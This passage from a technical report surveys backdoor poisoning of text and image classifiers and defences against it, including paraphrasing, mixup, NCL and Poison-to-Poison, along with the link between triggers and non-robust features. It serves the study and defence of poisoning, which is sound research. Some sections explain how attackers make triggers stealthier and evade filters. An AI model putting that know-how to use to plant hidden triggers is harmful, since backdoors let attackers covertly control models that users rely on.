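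The obvious problem is that the developer has to know the trigger. REACT, a defence proposed in *Large Language Models Are Better Adversaries*, accepts this limit and starts only after someone has detected and identified an attack. The developer then adds a small number of "antidote" examples, written in the style that serves as the trigger but with a label other than the target, and retrains the model. (Counterfactual augmentation applies a similar idea to ordinary shortcuts, whose cues a developer can at least guess.)

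### Mixing images

Mixing training examples with each other could dilute a backdoor even if the defender doesn't know the trigger. Two such methods come from image recognition. Mixup averages two images pixel by pixel and averages their labels in the same proportion. CutMix pastes a random rectangle from one image onto another and weights the labels by area. The claim that augmentation removes poison without reducing accuracy goes back to *Strong Data Augmentation Sanitizes Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks Without an Accuracy Tradeoff* (Borgnia, Cherepanova and colleagues, 2020), which tested both methods.

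They used CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small images in ten classes. The trigger was a 4 × 4 pixel patch, which they added to training images of the target class without changing any labels. They patched every image of that class in one version and a tenth of them in the other.

| | ASR, whole class patched | Clean accuracy | ASR, a tenth patched | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mixing | 100% | 85% | 57% | 94% |
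| Mixup | 100% | 85% | 42% | 95% |
| CutMix | 36% | 94% | 23% | 95% |

Most of CutMix's nine-point gain in accuracy comes from repairing damage done by the attack. When every image of a class had the patch, the undefended model learned to recognise the patch instead of the class. When only a tenth of the class's images had it, the undefended model reached 94% accuracy, and CutMix added one point.

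Mixup fails when the whole class is patched because an averaged image still contains a fainter patch, and the patch's strength matches the target label's share of the mix, so the correlation between them survives. CutMix often copies a part of the image that has no patch, or cuts the patch in two, so the model gets pieces of the target class without the trigger and has to learn what the class looks like. A follow-up paper, *DP-InstaHide* (Borgnia, Geiping and colleagues, 2021), confirmed the pattern over 20 runs. With the whole class patched, CutMix lowered the attack success rate from 98.3% to 14.1%, while mixup left it at 99.8%.

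Even for images, the claim that augmentation leaves accuracy unharmed needed qualifying. In the 2020 experiments, the strongest augmentations cut the success rate of a subtler attack that makes the model misjudge a single chosen image from 90% to 5%. But they also lowered accuracy by about five to six points, and an attacker who had prepared for them still succeeded 20% to 55% of the time. Instead of unharmed accuracy, the 2021 paper reports "only a small accuracy trade-off."

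The right alteration also depends on the trigger. In *DEEPSWEEP*, Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2021) evaluated 71 image alterations and chose six, some for retraining the model and some for cleaning its inputs. The combination greatly weakened eight known attacks. The researchers still think a defence against all backdoors would be extremely difficult to design, because an attacker can choose any trigger. They excluded triggers that form a natural part of the picture, such as glasses on a face, which are the image triggers most similar to syntactic or stylistic triggers in text.

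Neither mixing method transfers neatly to text. A program can average the vectors that represent two sentences, but not the sentences themselves. It can also join half of one review to half of another, but a trigger such as "cf" is then either fully present or absent, and half a review may not express half of its opinion. Text defences have mostly relied on paraphrasing instead.

### Paraphrasing inputs or training data

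Gupta and Krishna compared paraphrasing at both stages. Their clean-label attack inserted "cf" into genuine positive examples from SST-2, a dataset of film-review sentences. The attack needed close to 3,000 poisoned examples to reach an attack success rate of 100%, about ten times as many as an attack with wrong labels. They also used MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs labelled by whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it, or does neither.

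The paraphraser translates texts into French and back. One variant of the defence paraphrases only the inputs to the poisoned classifier. The other also paraphrases the training data and trains a new classifier on the result. For comparison, a crude baseline replaces half of the words in each input with other plausible words.

| | SST-2 accuracy | SST-2 ASR | MNLI accuracy | MNLI ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
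| No defence | 95.3% | 100% | 84.3% | 100% |
| Random replacement | 82.2% | 55.4% | 58.8% | 54.3% |
| ONION | 56.2% | 29.3% | 59.9% | 18.2% |
| Paraphrased inputs | 85.8% | 42.2% | 79.2% | 22.5% |
| Paraphrased training data | 87.4% | 35.2% | 82.1% | 13.4% |

Random replacement leaves half of the triggers in place, so a little over half of the attacks succeed, as expected. Paraphrasing does better on both measures, and paraphrasing the training data does better still. This further improvement is plausible because the new classifier has seen fewer triggers and has been trained on the kind of English that the translation program produces. The gain over paraphrasing inputs alone is modest, at seven points of ASR on SST-2 and nine on MNLI.

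ONION has the lowest ASR on SST-2 in this table, but its accuracy of 56.2% is barely better than chance. If the filtered classifier labels at most 29% of negative reviews as positive, it must misclassify more than half of the positive reviews. Qi and colleagues measured an accuracy loss of about one point with the same filter, so a different threshold is a likely cause of the difference.

Paraphrasing the training data lowered accuracy by eight points on SST-2 and two on MNLI, contrary to the claim that augmentation does not reduce accuracy. Part of the remaining attack success rate is ordinary error. On SST-2, a classifier with 87.4% accuracy would mislabel roughly 13% of negative reviews without any trigger, if its mistakes fall evenly on both classes. The backdoor would then account for about 22 of the 35 points. On MNLI, the remaining 13.4% may be mostly ordinary error.

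The results barely changed when Gupta and Krishna used wrongly labelled examples instead. With those examples, paraphrased training data gave 89.9% accuracy and an attack success rate (ASR) of 35.3% on SST-2. But every attack in the comparison used one rare string, which a translation program has a fair chance of dropping. A method that alters no text also beat both forms of paraphrasing. It trains 100 classifiers on separate parts of the data, then trains a final classifier on their combined predictions. On SST-2 it reached the same accuracy as paraphrased training data (87.7%), with an ASR of 13.3%.

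### Pulling copies of a text together

Noise-augmented contrastive learning (NCL) is a three-step method that combines all three effects. The defender needs no clean data and no knowledge of the trigger.

A paraphrasing model first writes three different paraphrases of every training example. The defender then corrects the labels by training a throwaway model on the original data, including the poisoned examples, and using it to classify the paraphrases. If paraphrasing removes the "cf" trigger from a poisoned negative review, the throwaway model will probably classify the paraphrase as negative. The majority classification becomes the new label for the three paraphrases and the original.

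The last step trains the final model on the enlarged dataset by minimising

(α·U + β·S + γ·C) / √(α + β + γ)

C is the ordinary classification error. S is small when texts with the same label have similar vectors inside the model. U is small when a text and its copies have similar vectors. For a text *i* and its copy *j*,

U = −ln [ e^(s_ij/τ) / ( e^(s_ij/τ) + Σ_k e^(s_ik/τ) ) ]

Here *s* is the similarity of two vectors, *k* runs over the texts in the same training batch that come from other originals, and τ is a constant set to 0.3. For example, a batch might contain one poisoned review, its paraphrase without the trigger, and one unrelated review that also contains "cf". If the vectors mostly reflect the trigger, the poisoned review might have a similarity of 0.2 to its own paraphrase and 0.9 to the unrelated review, which gives a U of 2.43. If the model ignores the trigger and the two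 similarities swap, U falls to 0.09. Training to reduce U therefore favours vectors that leave the trigger out.

The weight α sets the strength of this pull. A larger α lowers both the ASR and clean accuracy, so the defender uses the largest value that reduces accuracy on held-out data by less than one point. The table gives the ASR for BERT on SST-2, with 10% of the data poisoned for the word and sentence triggers and 20% for the others.

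| | Rare word | Inserted sentence | Biblical style | Syntactic | Mean clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 99.7% | 90.1% | 97.0% | 90.5% |
| ONION | 32.7% | 99.9% | 82.0% | 90.6% | 91.0% |
| NCL | 48.3% | 20.7% | 70.5% | 83.8% | 90.3% |
| NCL without S | 31.6% | 17.8% | 55.2% | 73.0% | 87.8% |

NCL is an advance against inserted-sentence triggers, which few input filters can stop. With NCL, these attacks succeed 20.7% of the time, about the rate Liu, Wang and colleagues measured for a model trained on clean data in a similar test. NCL does worse than ONION against rare-word triggers, and most attacks with a stylistic or syntactic trigger still succeed. Leaving out S strengthens the defence but lowers accuracy by almost three points. Even then, attacks with the syntactic trigger succeeded 94.9% of the time on AG News, a set of news summaries.

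Removing parts of the method shows which of them do the work.

| | Rare word | Biblical style |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrased copies only | 100% | 89.1% |
| Copies and corrected labels | 69.9% | 87.0% |
| Copies and contrastive terms (U and S) | 81.1% | 83.9% |
| Full NCL | 48.3% | 70.5% |

Training on three paraphrases of every example, with nothing else changed, did not weaken the rare-word backdoor at all. This is expected because the original poisoned reviews are still in the dataset, and all of them still pair "cf" with "positive". Plain augmentation adds examples without the trigger, but none that pair the trigger with another label.

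Correcting the labels creates examples that contain the trigger but not the target label, which contradicts the backdoor. The vote corrected 83% of the poisoned labels in the rare-word attack. In the example with 1,000 poisoned reviews, 830 originals would keep their "cf" but now be labelled "negative", and p(target | trigger) among the originals would fall from 1.0 to 0.17. The defender gets the benefit of antidotes without knowing the trigger. However, the vote also changes about 10% of the clean labels. With 9,000 clean reviews, that adds 900 errors, more than the number of poisoned labels it corrects. These errors do little harm to accuracy, probably because they don't follow any one pattern.

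For the syntactic trigger, the correction caught only 33% of the poisoned labels and altered about 23% of the clean ones. The paraphrase often keeps the sentence structure, so the throwaway model still predicts the target label and the vote keeps it. This step would have nothing to correct in a clean-label attack, where the poisoned examples already have the right labels. All the tests of NCL used attacks that relabel the poisoned examples.

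It is less clear why the contrastive terms help. In a test with 300 texts, adding a trigger word greatly changed the vectors of an ordinarily trained model but hardly changed those of a model trained with the contrastive terms and without corrected labels. Yet the second model's ASR was 81%. Either the small remaining change is enough to change the classifier's prediction, or the correlation coefficient used in the test is a poor measure of what the classifier responds to.

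Nothing in U is specific to triggers. If the paraphrases swap "film" for "movie", the same pull should make the model less sensitive to that choice too. The NCL experiments measured only planted triggers and clean accuracy, so they don't show whether this happens.

### When the altered copies keep the trigger

An alteration that leaves the trigger intact offers no protection, and it may help the attacker. Suppose each of 1,000 poisoned reviews opens with a "when" clause, and a program writes three copies of each with different words but the same structure. The model now trains on 4,000 such reviews, though the poisoning rate is unchanged because the clean reviews have multiplied too. But the model can no longer fit the poisoned reviews by memorising their wording, and the clause is now the most consistent thing they share. The contrastive terms have the same weakness. If a review and its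 paraphrase are both in a biblical style, their vectors can match perfectly and still encode that style.

The problem gets worse if the alteration also blurs the text's meaning, as synonym replacement easily does. *Defending Against Stealthy Backdoor Attacks* gives an example in which "where you want to be" became "where you deprivation to be", which ruins the meaning but keeps the clause. In the toy model from the start of the report, a clean-label example with a score of +4 pushes up the trigger's weight with a force of 0.018. If clumsy synonyms weaken the praise until the review scores only +1, the force grows to 0.269, about 15 times as much.

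Attackers exploit the same effect deliberately. Gupta and Krishna needed about a fifth as many clean-label examples when they used texts that a clean classifier misclassified. *Large Language Models Are Better Adversaries* found that every attack it tested became more effective when the poisoned examples were those hardest for a clean model. An augmentation that damages the content but leaves the trigger intact would produce such examples by accident.

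This is a prediction from how training works, and the measurements so far show only that augmentation fails to protect the model. With biblical style as the trigger, the ASR was 89% with added paraphrases and 90% without them. Undefended attacks already succeed nearly every time, so such tests have little room to show an increase. A test at a low poisoning rate, where the undefended attack succeeds perhaps a third of the time, would be more informative.

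The natural remedy is to vary the kind of feature the trigger uses, for example by giving each copy a different sentence structure or style. The defender then has to guess the kind of trigger, but not the specific trigger. The defender also needs a paraphraser that can change a sentence's form without changing the opinion it expresses.

### Adding a harmless trigger

Poison-to-Poison (P2P) leaves the attacker's trigger in place and adds a second one. In *P2P*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) reserve examples amounting to 20% to 30% of the training data, add the defender's trigger to each, and give them new labels. If the original labels are 0 for "negative" and 1 for "positive", a negative review with the defender's trigger is labelled 2 and a positive one 3. The model trains on these examples together with the untrusted data. In use, the system adds the defender's trigger to every input,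 accepts only 2 or 3 as an answer, and converts it back to 0 or 1.

The attacker has trained the model to answer 1 when a review contains "cf". The defender has trained it to answer 2 or 3, depending on the review's content, whenever the harmless trigger is present. For tasks where the model writes text, the defender trains it to begin its answer with a fixed prefix when the harmless trigger is present, instead of using new labels.

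Zhao and colleagues tested this on much larger models than BERT, poisoning 2% of the data, or 5% for the syntactic trigger. For Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters on SST-2, the ASR fell from 100% to 4.1% for a rare word, from 100% to 4.3% for an inserted sentence, and from 99.8% to 10.7% for a syntactic trigger. Clean accuracy rose slightly, to between 96% and 97%, so the ASRs for the rare word and the inserted sentence were only a little above the ordinary error rate of 3% to 4%. On AG News, the ASR was 2% or less for every attack, but accuracy fell by about one point. The defence was weakest on customer reviews, where up to 20% of attacks still succeeded. On mathematical problems, the ASR fell from above 90% to below 1% for Qwen 3, which also has eight billion parameters.

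These are the best results for any augmentation described here, and the only ones that come close to removing poison without loss of accuracy. The theoretical argument behind them is weaker than the results. Zhao and colleagues write the ASR as

ASR = α·ε + (1 − α)·β

where α is the probability that the model answers with a new label, ε the probability that this label stands for the attacker's target, and β the probability of the target when the model uses an old label. Training should bring α close to 1, which leaves an ASR of ε. But label 3 means "positive" just as label 1 does, so using the new labels does not by itself stop the attack. The argument simply assumes that ε goes to zero.

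Whether data augmentation weakens a backdoor should depend on where the reserved examples come from. If the defender draws 20% of a poisoned dataset at random, the sample will include about 200 of its 1,000 poisoned reviews. These contain "cf" and get the label 3, so the model learns the attacker's rule from the new labels as well. Zhao and colleagues describe the reserved examples in one place as part of the untrusted dataset and in another as text from a language model or the internet, and they acknowledge that these examples may bring their own risks. A defender would be wise to use a trusted source. Training on the reserved examples alone lowered accuracy on AG News by 8.5 points, so it is not a substitute for augmentation.

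P2P also leaves the original backdoor in place. The poisoned reviews are still in the training data with their old labels, so a model that receives "cf" without the defender's trigger will probably still give the attacker's chosen output. Whoever runs the model must therefore add the harmless trigger to every input. Zhao and colleagues (2026) recommended P2P for models that customers use through a provider, which can build the trigger into its own system. It does not suit a developer who wants to release the weights.

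Two related methods also try to remove the backdoor. *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026) trains the model until the attacker's trigger and the defender's share one internal representation, then breaks that representation with further training. *Backdoor Collapse* (2026) uses known triggers to gather unknown backdoors together, then fine-tunes the model to restore normal answers. It reports an average attack success rate of 4.41%, with accuracy within half a point of the original model's.

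## Is a backdoor trigger the same kind of thing as a non-robust feature?

If a model learns a planted trigger and an ordinary surface cue in the same way, a defence against one might also reduce the model's reliance on the other. The best-known theory of why models rely on fragile cues comes from image recognition, where it explains adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has changed too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make a classifier give a wrong answer. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that many of these inputs exploit patterns that really do predict the label. Earlier explanations mostly treated adversarial examples as accidents, caused by chance patterns in the training data or by the geometry of high-dimensional spaces.

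### Useful features and robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function *f* that turns an input *x* into a number. They scale it so that its mean over the data is 0 and its variance is 1. With two classes, the label *y* is +1 or −1. A feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ above zero, if

E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ

where E is the average over the data. In other words, the feature correlates with the label.

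Now suppose an adversary may change each input by some δ from a set of permitted changes, Δ(x). The feature is γ-robustly useful, for some γ above zero, if

E[ min over δ in Δ(x) of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ

so that it still correlates with the label after the adversary has made the worst permitted change to every input. A useful, non-robust feature passes the first test with a ρ clearly above zero but fails the second even with γ at zero.

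Suppose that every review contains either "film" or "movie", and that "film" appears in 70% of the positive reviews and 30% of the negative ones. Let *f* be +1 for "film" and −1 for "movie". Then y · f is +1 for 70% of reviews and −1 for the other 30%, so the feature's usefulness is 0.4. An adversary who may swap the two words can make y · f equal −1 in every review, so the feature is non-robust.

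The same calculation works for a trigger in a dataset where 100 of 10,000 reviews contain "cf", all 100 are labelled positive, and the adversary can insert or delete "cf" at will.

| | "film" | "cf" |
|---|---|---|
| Share of reviews that contain it | 50% | 1% |
| Share of those with a positive label | 70% | 100% |
| Usefulness | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Average after the worst edits | −1.0 | −4.9 |

The trigger "cf" and the word "film" are both useful, non-robust features of this dataset. The trigger predicts the label perfectly wherever it occurs, but it is only a quarter as useful as "film" because usefulness is an average over all reviews, and 99% of them do not contain "cf".

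Ordinary training rewards any feature that correlates with the label, whether or not an adversary could reverse that correlation. Ilyas and colleagues point out that a classifier has no reason to prefer the features people would use to recognise an animal, such as its ears or tail, if some other pattern predicts the label just as well.

### Training on labels that look wrong

To test the theory, Ilyas and colleagues took images from CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, and chose a new label for each at random. If an image showed a dog and its new label was "cat", they adjusted the pixels slightly until an ordinary classifier called it a cat, then labelled it "cat". The image still looked like a dog to a person, so most of the labels in the new dataset looked wrong. They then trained a new classifier on this dataset and tested it on the original test images with their true labels.

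If the pixel changes were meaningless noise, the fresh classifier should have scored about 10%, the rate for guessing among ten classes. It scored 63.3%, compared with 95.3% for a classifier trained on the original images. In a harder version, every image of one class received the same wrong label, so all dogs might be labelled cats. A classifier that learned what dogs look like would then call real dogs cats and fail the test. The fresh classifier still scored 43.7%. On a reduced version of ImageNet, a much larger image collection, the scores were 87.9% in the first version and 64.4% in the harder one. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10 and got 62.0% and 33.4%.

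This happens because the altered dog photograph contains faint patterns that usually appear in photographs of cats. The new classifier learns those patterns and then finds them in real cat photographs. Models use such features because they help predict the label, so a defender who wants a model to stop using them has to train it for something besides accuracy. The theory also explains why an adversarial example made for one classifier often fools another, since both have learned similar patterns from similar data.

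The relabelled dataset looks a lot like a dirty-label poisoned one, because each image combines a small pattern with a label that contradicts its visible content. But a non-robust feature in the sense of Ilyas and colleagues helps with the real task, whereas a planted trigger predicts the label only in data the attacker has altered. For example, a classifier trained on reviews in which only "cf" predicted the label would do no better than guessing on ordinary reviews, because they don't contain "cf".

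### Are these features real?

Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, accept the relabelling result but dispute what the fresh classifier has learned. They suspected that many non-robust features are fragments of meaningful ones, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers, rather than accidents of the dataset. They trained a classifier on relabelled images, in which mainly non-robust features predicted the label, and tested it on images rebuilt to preserve only the features that a robust classifier uses. If the two kinds of feature had nothing in common, the classifier should have done no better than guessing. It scored 21% to 23% on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%, and 24% to 31% on a nine-class version of ImageNet, where guessing gives 11%.

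Some of that success could come from robust features that leaked into the random relabelling. With the fixed relabelling, which penalises any robust feature the classifier learns, the scores were 11% to 14% on CIFAR-10 and 22% to 24% on ImageNet. The overlap is therefore clear on ImageNet and may be slight on CIFAR-10. Where there is overlap, a defence that removed every non-robust feature would also remove real evidence about the label. A rare string like "cf" has no such connection to the content, so a defender can remove it without losing any of that evidence.

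*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) concludes that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of learning. It compares them directly to backdoor patterns, which also produce the desired label without meaning anything. Li and colleagues built one version of CIFAR-10 with only non-robust features and another with only robust ones. They trained networks on each version using ordinary training with labels and three methods without labels, which included filling in hidden parts of an image and removing noise from it. They then added a simple classifier to each network and compared its accuracy with what the same method achieved on natural images. With the least favourable method, robust features kept 79.1% of the natural accuracy and non-robust features only 30.7%. Non-robust features extracted from the networks trained without labels also transferred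 poorly.

The comparison is suggestive, but training without labels does little to preserve a faint pattern that is useful only for predicting them. The result may therefore show that these features have a narrow use, not that they carry no information. It is also doubtful that the result extends to text, because models such as BERT are first trained to fill in hidden words, which encourages them to represent nearly every word they read. A word such as "film" is therefore not a faint signal that only some training methods pick up.

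Crawford and colleagues show that some adversarial examples don't use any feature of the data. They attacked one classifier and gave the altered images to four others, which they had trained in the same way from different random starting points. If the four also changed their predictions, the attack had altered something that all of the models had learned from the data. If they didn't, the attack had exploited what they call an adversarial bug, a flaw specific to the first model. When each pixel could change by at most one of 255 brightness levels, 64% of the successful attacks left the other four classifiers almost unaffected, compared with 0.2% when each pixel could change by up to eight levels. The cut-off between the two types of attack is somewhat arbitrary, and they expect some attacks to fall in between.

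The distinction matters for defences that alter the input. Crawford and colleagues deliberately made images that fooled only one classifier, then cropped, rotated and recoloured them at random. About 86% returned to their true label, whereas 95% of images from an ordinary attack kept the false label. Such random alterations mostly remove the effect of bugs but not of learned features. A planted trigger is like a feature in this respect, because any model that trains on the poisoned data can learn it.

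Another explanation attributes part of the weakness to how a network stores information. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions, so activating one also slightly activates others. Suppose 50 features each overlap with a target feature by 0.1, and an adversary raises each of them by 0.1. Each contributes only 0.01 to the target, but together they contribute 0.5. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, trained small networks to store 100 features in 20 units. The networks with more superposition were generally easier to attack, and adversarial training reduced the superposition. In a real image classifier, they could show only that adversarial training reduced superposition, and they measured this indirectly. They interpret the relabelling experiment as evidence that the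 altered pixels activate combinations of useful features, from which the fresh classifier could still learn something. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) is more cautious, and concludes that superposition is sufficient for this vulnerability but not that it is necessary.

If the weakness lies partly in the model, cleaning the data will not fully remove it. Ilyas and colleagues got some robustness from ordinary training on images restricted to robust features, but in the replication by Crawford and colleagues, such a classifier kept only 42% accuracy against changes of up to three brightness levels, while an adversarially trained one kept 83%. At eight levels, the figures were 2% and 62%. Crawford and colleagues found that the classifier had gone back to using non-robust features, although the dataset was built to exclude them.

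### A hat on a cat

In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) ask whether a defender can tell a trigger from a natural feature. They pasted computer-generated hats onto cat pictures in ImageNet and kept the correct labels. The trained classifier then tended to label other pictures as cats when they added a hat. Each poisoned picture was at least fairly plausible, since cats sometimes wear hats.

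Their other case needed no poisoning. Adding a small tennis ball to a picture could make a classifier trained on the ordinary ImageNet data answer "tennis ball". An attacker could use the ball exactly like a planted trigger. (It is a slightly awkward example, because a picture with a tennis ball in it does contain a tennis ball. They also cite antlers, which make a CIFAR-10 classifier more likely to see a deer.)

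Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that detecting a backdoor is an ill-defined task unless the defender assumes something about natural data or about the attack. Suppose an attacker makes a dataset by pasting hats onto photographs of cats, and an identical dataset comes from photographing cats that were wearing hats. A detector that examines only the data must give the same answer for both, so it is wrong about one of them.

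This argument rests on examples, not a theorem about real images, and it applies only to a defender who has nothing but the dataset. With a record of who supplied each picture, or a trusted sample of cat photographs, the defender could distinguish the two cases. Some triggers are also easy to find. For example, "cf" is clearly not a natural feature of film reviews. But a defence that works because "cf" looks odd may fail if an attacker chooses a trigger that doesn't.

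### The strongest feature in the data

Since some assumption is unavoidable, Khaddaj and colleagues propose one that follows from the attacker's own goal, namely that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training data. They define a feature here as a yes-or-no property φ, such as "contains a hat". Its support is the set of training examples that have the property. Its output function, g(k), is the average output of the model on examples with the feature when exactly *k* other examples with the feature were in the training data. The output is a score for the label that the example carries in the dataset, which for a poisoned example is the attacker's label. The *k*-strength of the feature is the gain from one more example:

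s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

Suppose reviews with "cf" score −4 for "positive" when the training data has no other such reviews, +1.0 when it has 50 and +1.1 when it has 51. The 50-strength of "cf" is then 0.1. By contrast, adding one more review with "film" to thousands of others would barely change the score for reviews with "film". Strength therefore measures how much a model learns from each example of a rare feature, which the definition of usefulness leaves out.

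The assumption compares the trigger with other features that occur in equally many examples. Khaddaj and colleagues justify it by arguing that a successful attack must raise g from a low value to a high one over a limited number of poisoned examples, so the gain per example must be large at some point. If another feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger, so a defender would have no reason to remove the planted one first.

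To apply this, they trained 100,000 small networks on random parts of CIFAR-10 and estimated how much each training image affected the model's output on every other. They then searched for groups of images that strongly raised each other's scores, removed the tenth of the data that appeared in these groups most often (a fifth for one attack with more poison), and trained again. Across eight attacks, this raised accuracy on images with the trigger from 11–76% to 83–85% and lowered accuracy on clean images by 1.6 to 3.3 points.

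The assumption at first failed for one attack, which had poisoned 5% of the images. A random half of the data already contained enough poisoned images for the trigger to have its full effect, so adding another made no difference and the trigger's strength was close to zero. The strength score therefore separated poisoned from clean images only slightly better than chance. When Khaddaj and colleagues trained on random 30% samples instead, the separation became almost perfect. Their justification guarantees that the trigger's effect rises steeply at some number of poisoned images, but not at the number present in the defender's samples.

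This method also has a downside when nobody has attacked, because it removes the same share of the data either way. Khaddaj and colleagues give a rare breed of dog as an example of a strong natural feature, since a single extra picture quickly improves accuracy on that breed. In a clean dataset, the method may delete such pictures.

### What each defence takes for granted

Khaddaj and colleagues sort earlier defences by what they assume and describe how each assumption can fail. The table adds their own.

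| Assumption | What the defender does | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned and clean examples look different inside the model | Removes the outliers | The attacker designs poison that blends in |
| The trigger has a known form, such as a small patch | Searches for patterns of that form | The trigger is large but looks natural, like a hat |
| Poisoned examples do not help accuracy on clean data | Drops examples that don't fit with the rest | Correctly labelled poison can be compatible with clean data |
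| Important natural features occur in more examples than the attacker can alter | Combines models trained on separate parts of the data | Many important features are rare, so the guarantee covers only a little poison |
| The trigger is the strongest feature | Removes the examples that support it | Its effect has levelled off, or a natural feature is stronger |

The text filters ONION and AttDef also rest on assumptions about the trigger's form, which an inserted sentence breaks.

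A few trusted examples make a different assumption possible. *EX-RAY* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2021), which studies image models, assumes that a natural trigger consists of features that already distinguish the two classes, while a planted one consists of something else. Juncos and hummingbirds, for instance, differ in their eyes and beaks, and a small patch showing a junco's eyes and beak made a clean ImageNet model misclassify 78% of hummingbirds as juncos.

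EX-RAY starts with a suspected trigger that another program has found. It uses clean pictures of both classes to look for the smallest set of internal units whose values, when swapped between the classes, also swap the model's answers. It then finds the units that distinguish pictures of the first class from the same pictures with the trigger added. If the two sets largely overlap, EX-RAY classifies the trigger as natural.

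Such a check is needed because natural triggers are common. In one round of TrojAI, a backdoor-detection competition run by the US intelligence research agency IARPA, up to 40% of the 552 clean models had natural triggers that were hard to tell from planted ones. EX-RAY removed 78% to 100% of a leading scanner's false alarms, but missed up to 30% more of the planted backdoors. An attacker could presumably make it miss more by building the trigger out of features of the target class. Liu and colleagues also report that planted backdoors are easier to repair than natural ones. Further training on ordinary data can correct a planted backdoor because the backdoor conflicts with that data, whereas a natural one may reflect a real similarity between two classes.

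### When a small change means the same meaning

For images, researchers usually define the permitted changes Δ(x) by size, for example by letting each pixel change by up to eight brightness levels. Words have no equivalent measure of size. *Evaluating Text Classification Robustness to Part-of-Speech Adversarial Examples* (Samadi and Sullivan, 2024) points out that a reader can always see a change to a text, so researchers instead require changes to preserve the meaning, though the changes often fail to do so.

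The answer therefore depends on which edits a researcher permits. If an adversary may insert meaningless strings, "cf" is non-robust, as calculated above. If the adversary may only replace words with synonyms, they can't add "cf" to a review or remove it. Its usefulness then stays at 0.10 under the worst permitted edit, so it is a robust feature by the formal definition. The same is true of a hat in an image, because an adversary can't draw one by changing each pixel by eight levels. Many triggers involve changes that research on robustness doesn't consider, so a model that resists every permitted change could still respond to them.

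*Improving the Adversarial Robustness of NLP Models by Information Bottleneck* (2022) applies the distinction between robust and non-robust features to BERT. It adds a layer after BERT that limits the information that reaches the classifier, in the hope that non-robust features will be lost first. The layer raised accuracy from 2.7% to 37.1% under attack by TextFooler, a program that replaces words with similar ones. The result fits the theory, but the paper assumes that the lost information consisted of non-robust features. A text version of the relabelling experiment would be a more direct test, but it would be difficult to run because replacing enough words to change a classifier's prediction may also change how a reader would label the text, which would make the new label correct.

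In language, a word can be an unreliable cue and still be indispensable. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) distinguishes such words from irrelevant cues using two probabilities. The probability of necessity is the chance that the true label would change if something else replaced the cue. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the cue to a text with a different label would produce the label in question. A director's name in a film review scores low on both. The word "not" scores high on necessity, since removing it often reverses the meaning, but low on sufficiency, since its presence alone doesn't determine the label. *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) makes a related distinction between cues that are suspect because a single word predicts the label and cues that are suspect because changing them should make no difference.

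The trigger "cf" is neither necessary nor sufficient for the target label when examples are labelled correctly. Poisoned labels make it look fully sufficient, and the model learns to treat it that way. An ideal classifier would ignore "cf" and the director's name, but it would have to use "not".

A test for reliance on a cue has to account for whether the cue should affect the verdict. A tester can swap one director's name for another and count how many verdicts change. Removing "not" should change the verdict, so the tester has to keep it and vary the words around it, which introduces other difficulties. Joshi and colleagues demonstrate this with pairs of sentences that share most of their words, although the second does not follow from the first. RoBERTa-large, a successor to BERT, judged 93.6% of such pairs correctly when they came from a standard dataset and 56.2% when they came from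 a test set built to expose reliance on shared words. That test set also contained unfamiliar grammar, so the lower score does not measure reliance on shared words alone.

### How strong a cue has to be

Even if a trigger and a natural cue are both features, they can differ greatly in how much control they give an attacker. In the toy classifier that adds up word weights, "cf" had a weight of +9, enough to overturn a typical negative review at −4. The evidence justifies a much smaller weight for "film". If the words in a review are independent of one another given the label, that weight is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, and the weight for "movie" is −0.85.

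Replacing "movie" with "film" therefore adds 1.7 to the score. The typical negative review moves from −4 to −2.3, which raises its probability of being positive from 2% to only 9%. A borderline negative review at −1 becomes positive, with a probability of 67%. An attacker would need several such cues to overturn the typical review. Five swaps of the same strength would raise its probability of being positive to about 99%, but the attacker would have to find five suitable words in that review.

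The two weights differ because clean reviews in the training data limit the weight of "film" but not that of "cf". *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* formalises this by treating a trigger as a feature that the attacker adds to those already in the input. In a dirty-label attack, the false labels also force the model to give the trigger enough weight to override everything else. A model can learn "film" from correctly labelled reviews without giving it enough weight to override words like "dull".

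A natural cue comes close to a trigger when a model gives it far more weight than the evidence supports. *Securing Code Understanding* (2026), which examines models that read computer code, defines natural backdoors this way. For example, the function strcpy is a legitimate sign of a security flaw because programmers often misuse it to write past the end of a block of memory. It becomes a natural backdoor only if the model relies on it abnormally, and the paper concedes that the boundary is not always clear. In the toy classifier, a weight of +4 for "film" and −4 for "movie" would be abnormal in this sense. Replacing "movie" with "film" would move the typical negative review from −4 to +4.

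An attacker can also make a planted cue more like a natural one. Joshi and colleagues did something similar for research purposes when they added two exclamation marks to a quarter of their training examples and arranged for 90% of those to have the same label. A clean-label attack makes the cue more natural still by leaving every label true, and an attacker can use a style or sentence structure that ordinary writers also use as the trigger. Many defences depend on false labels and strange words. The label-correcting vote in NCL, for example, has no wrong labels to correct in a clean-label attack, or in correctly labelled examples that contain a natural cue like "film".

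## Does a model still rely on surface cues once the trigger is gone?

At best, a backdoor defence produces a model that behaves as if it had never been poisoned. Researchers can study such a model directly by training one on clean data. If its predictions still change because of words irrelevant to the task, then even a defence that removes a backdoor perfectly will leave that weakness in place.

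### Planted triggers in a clean model

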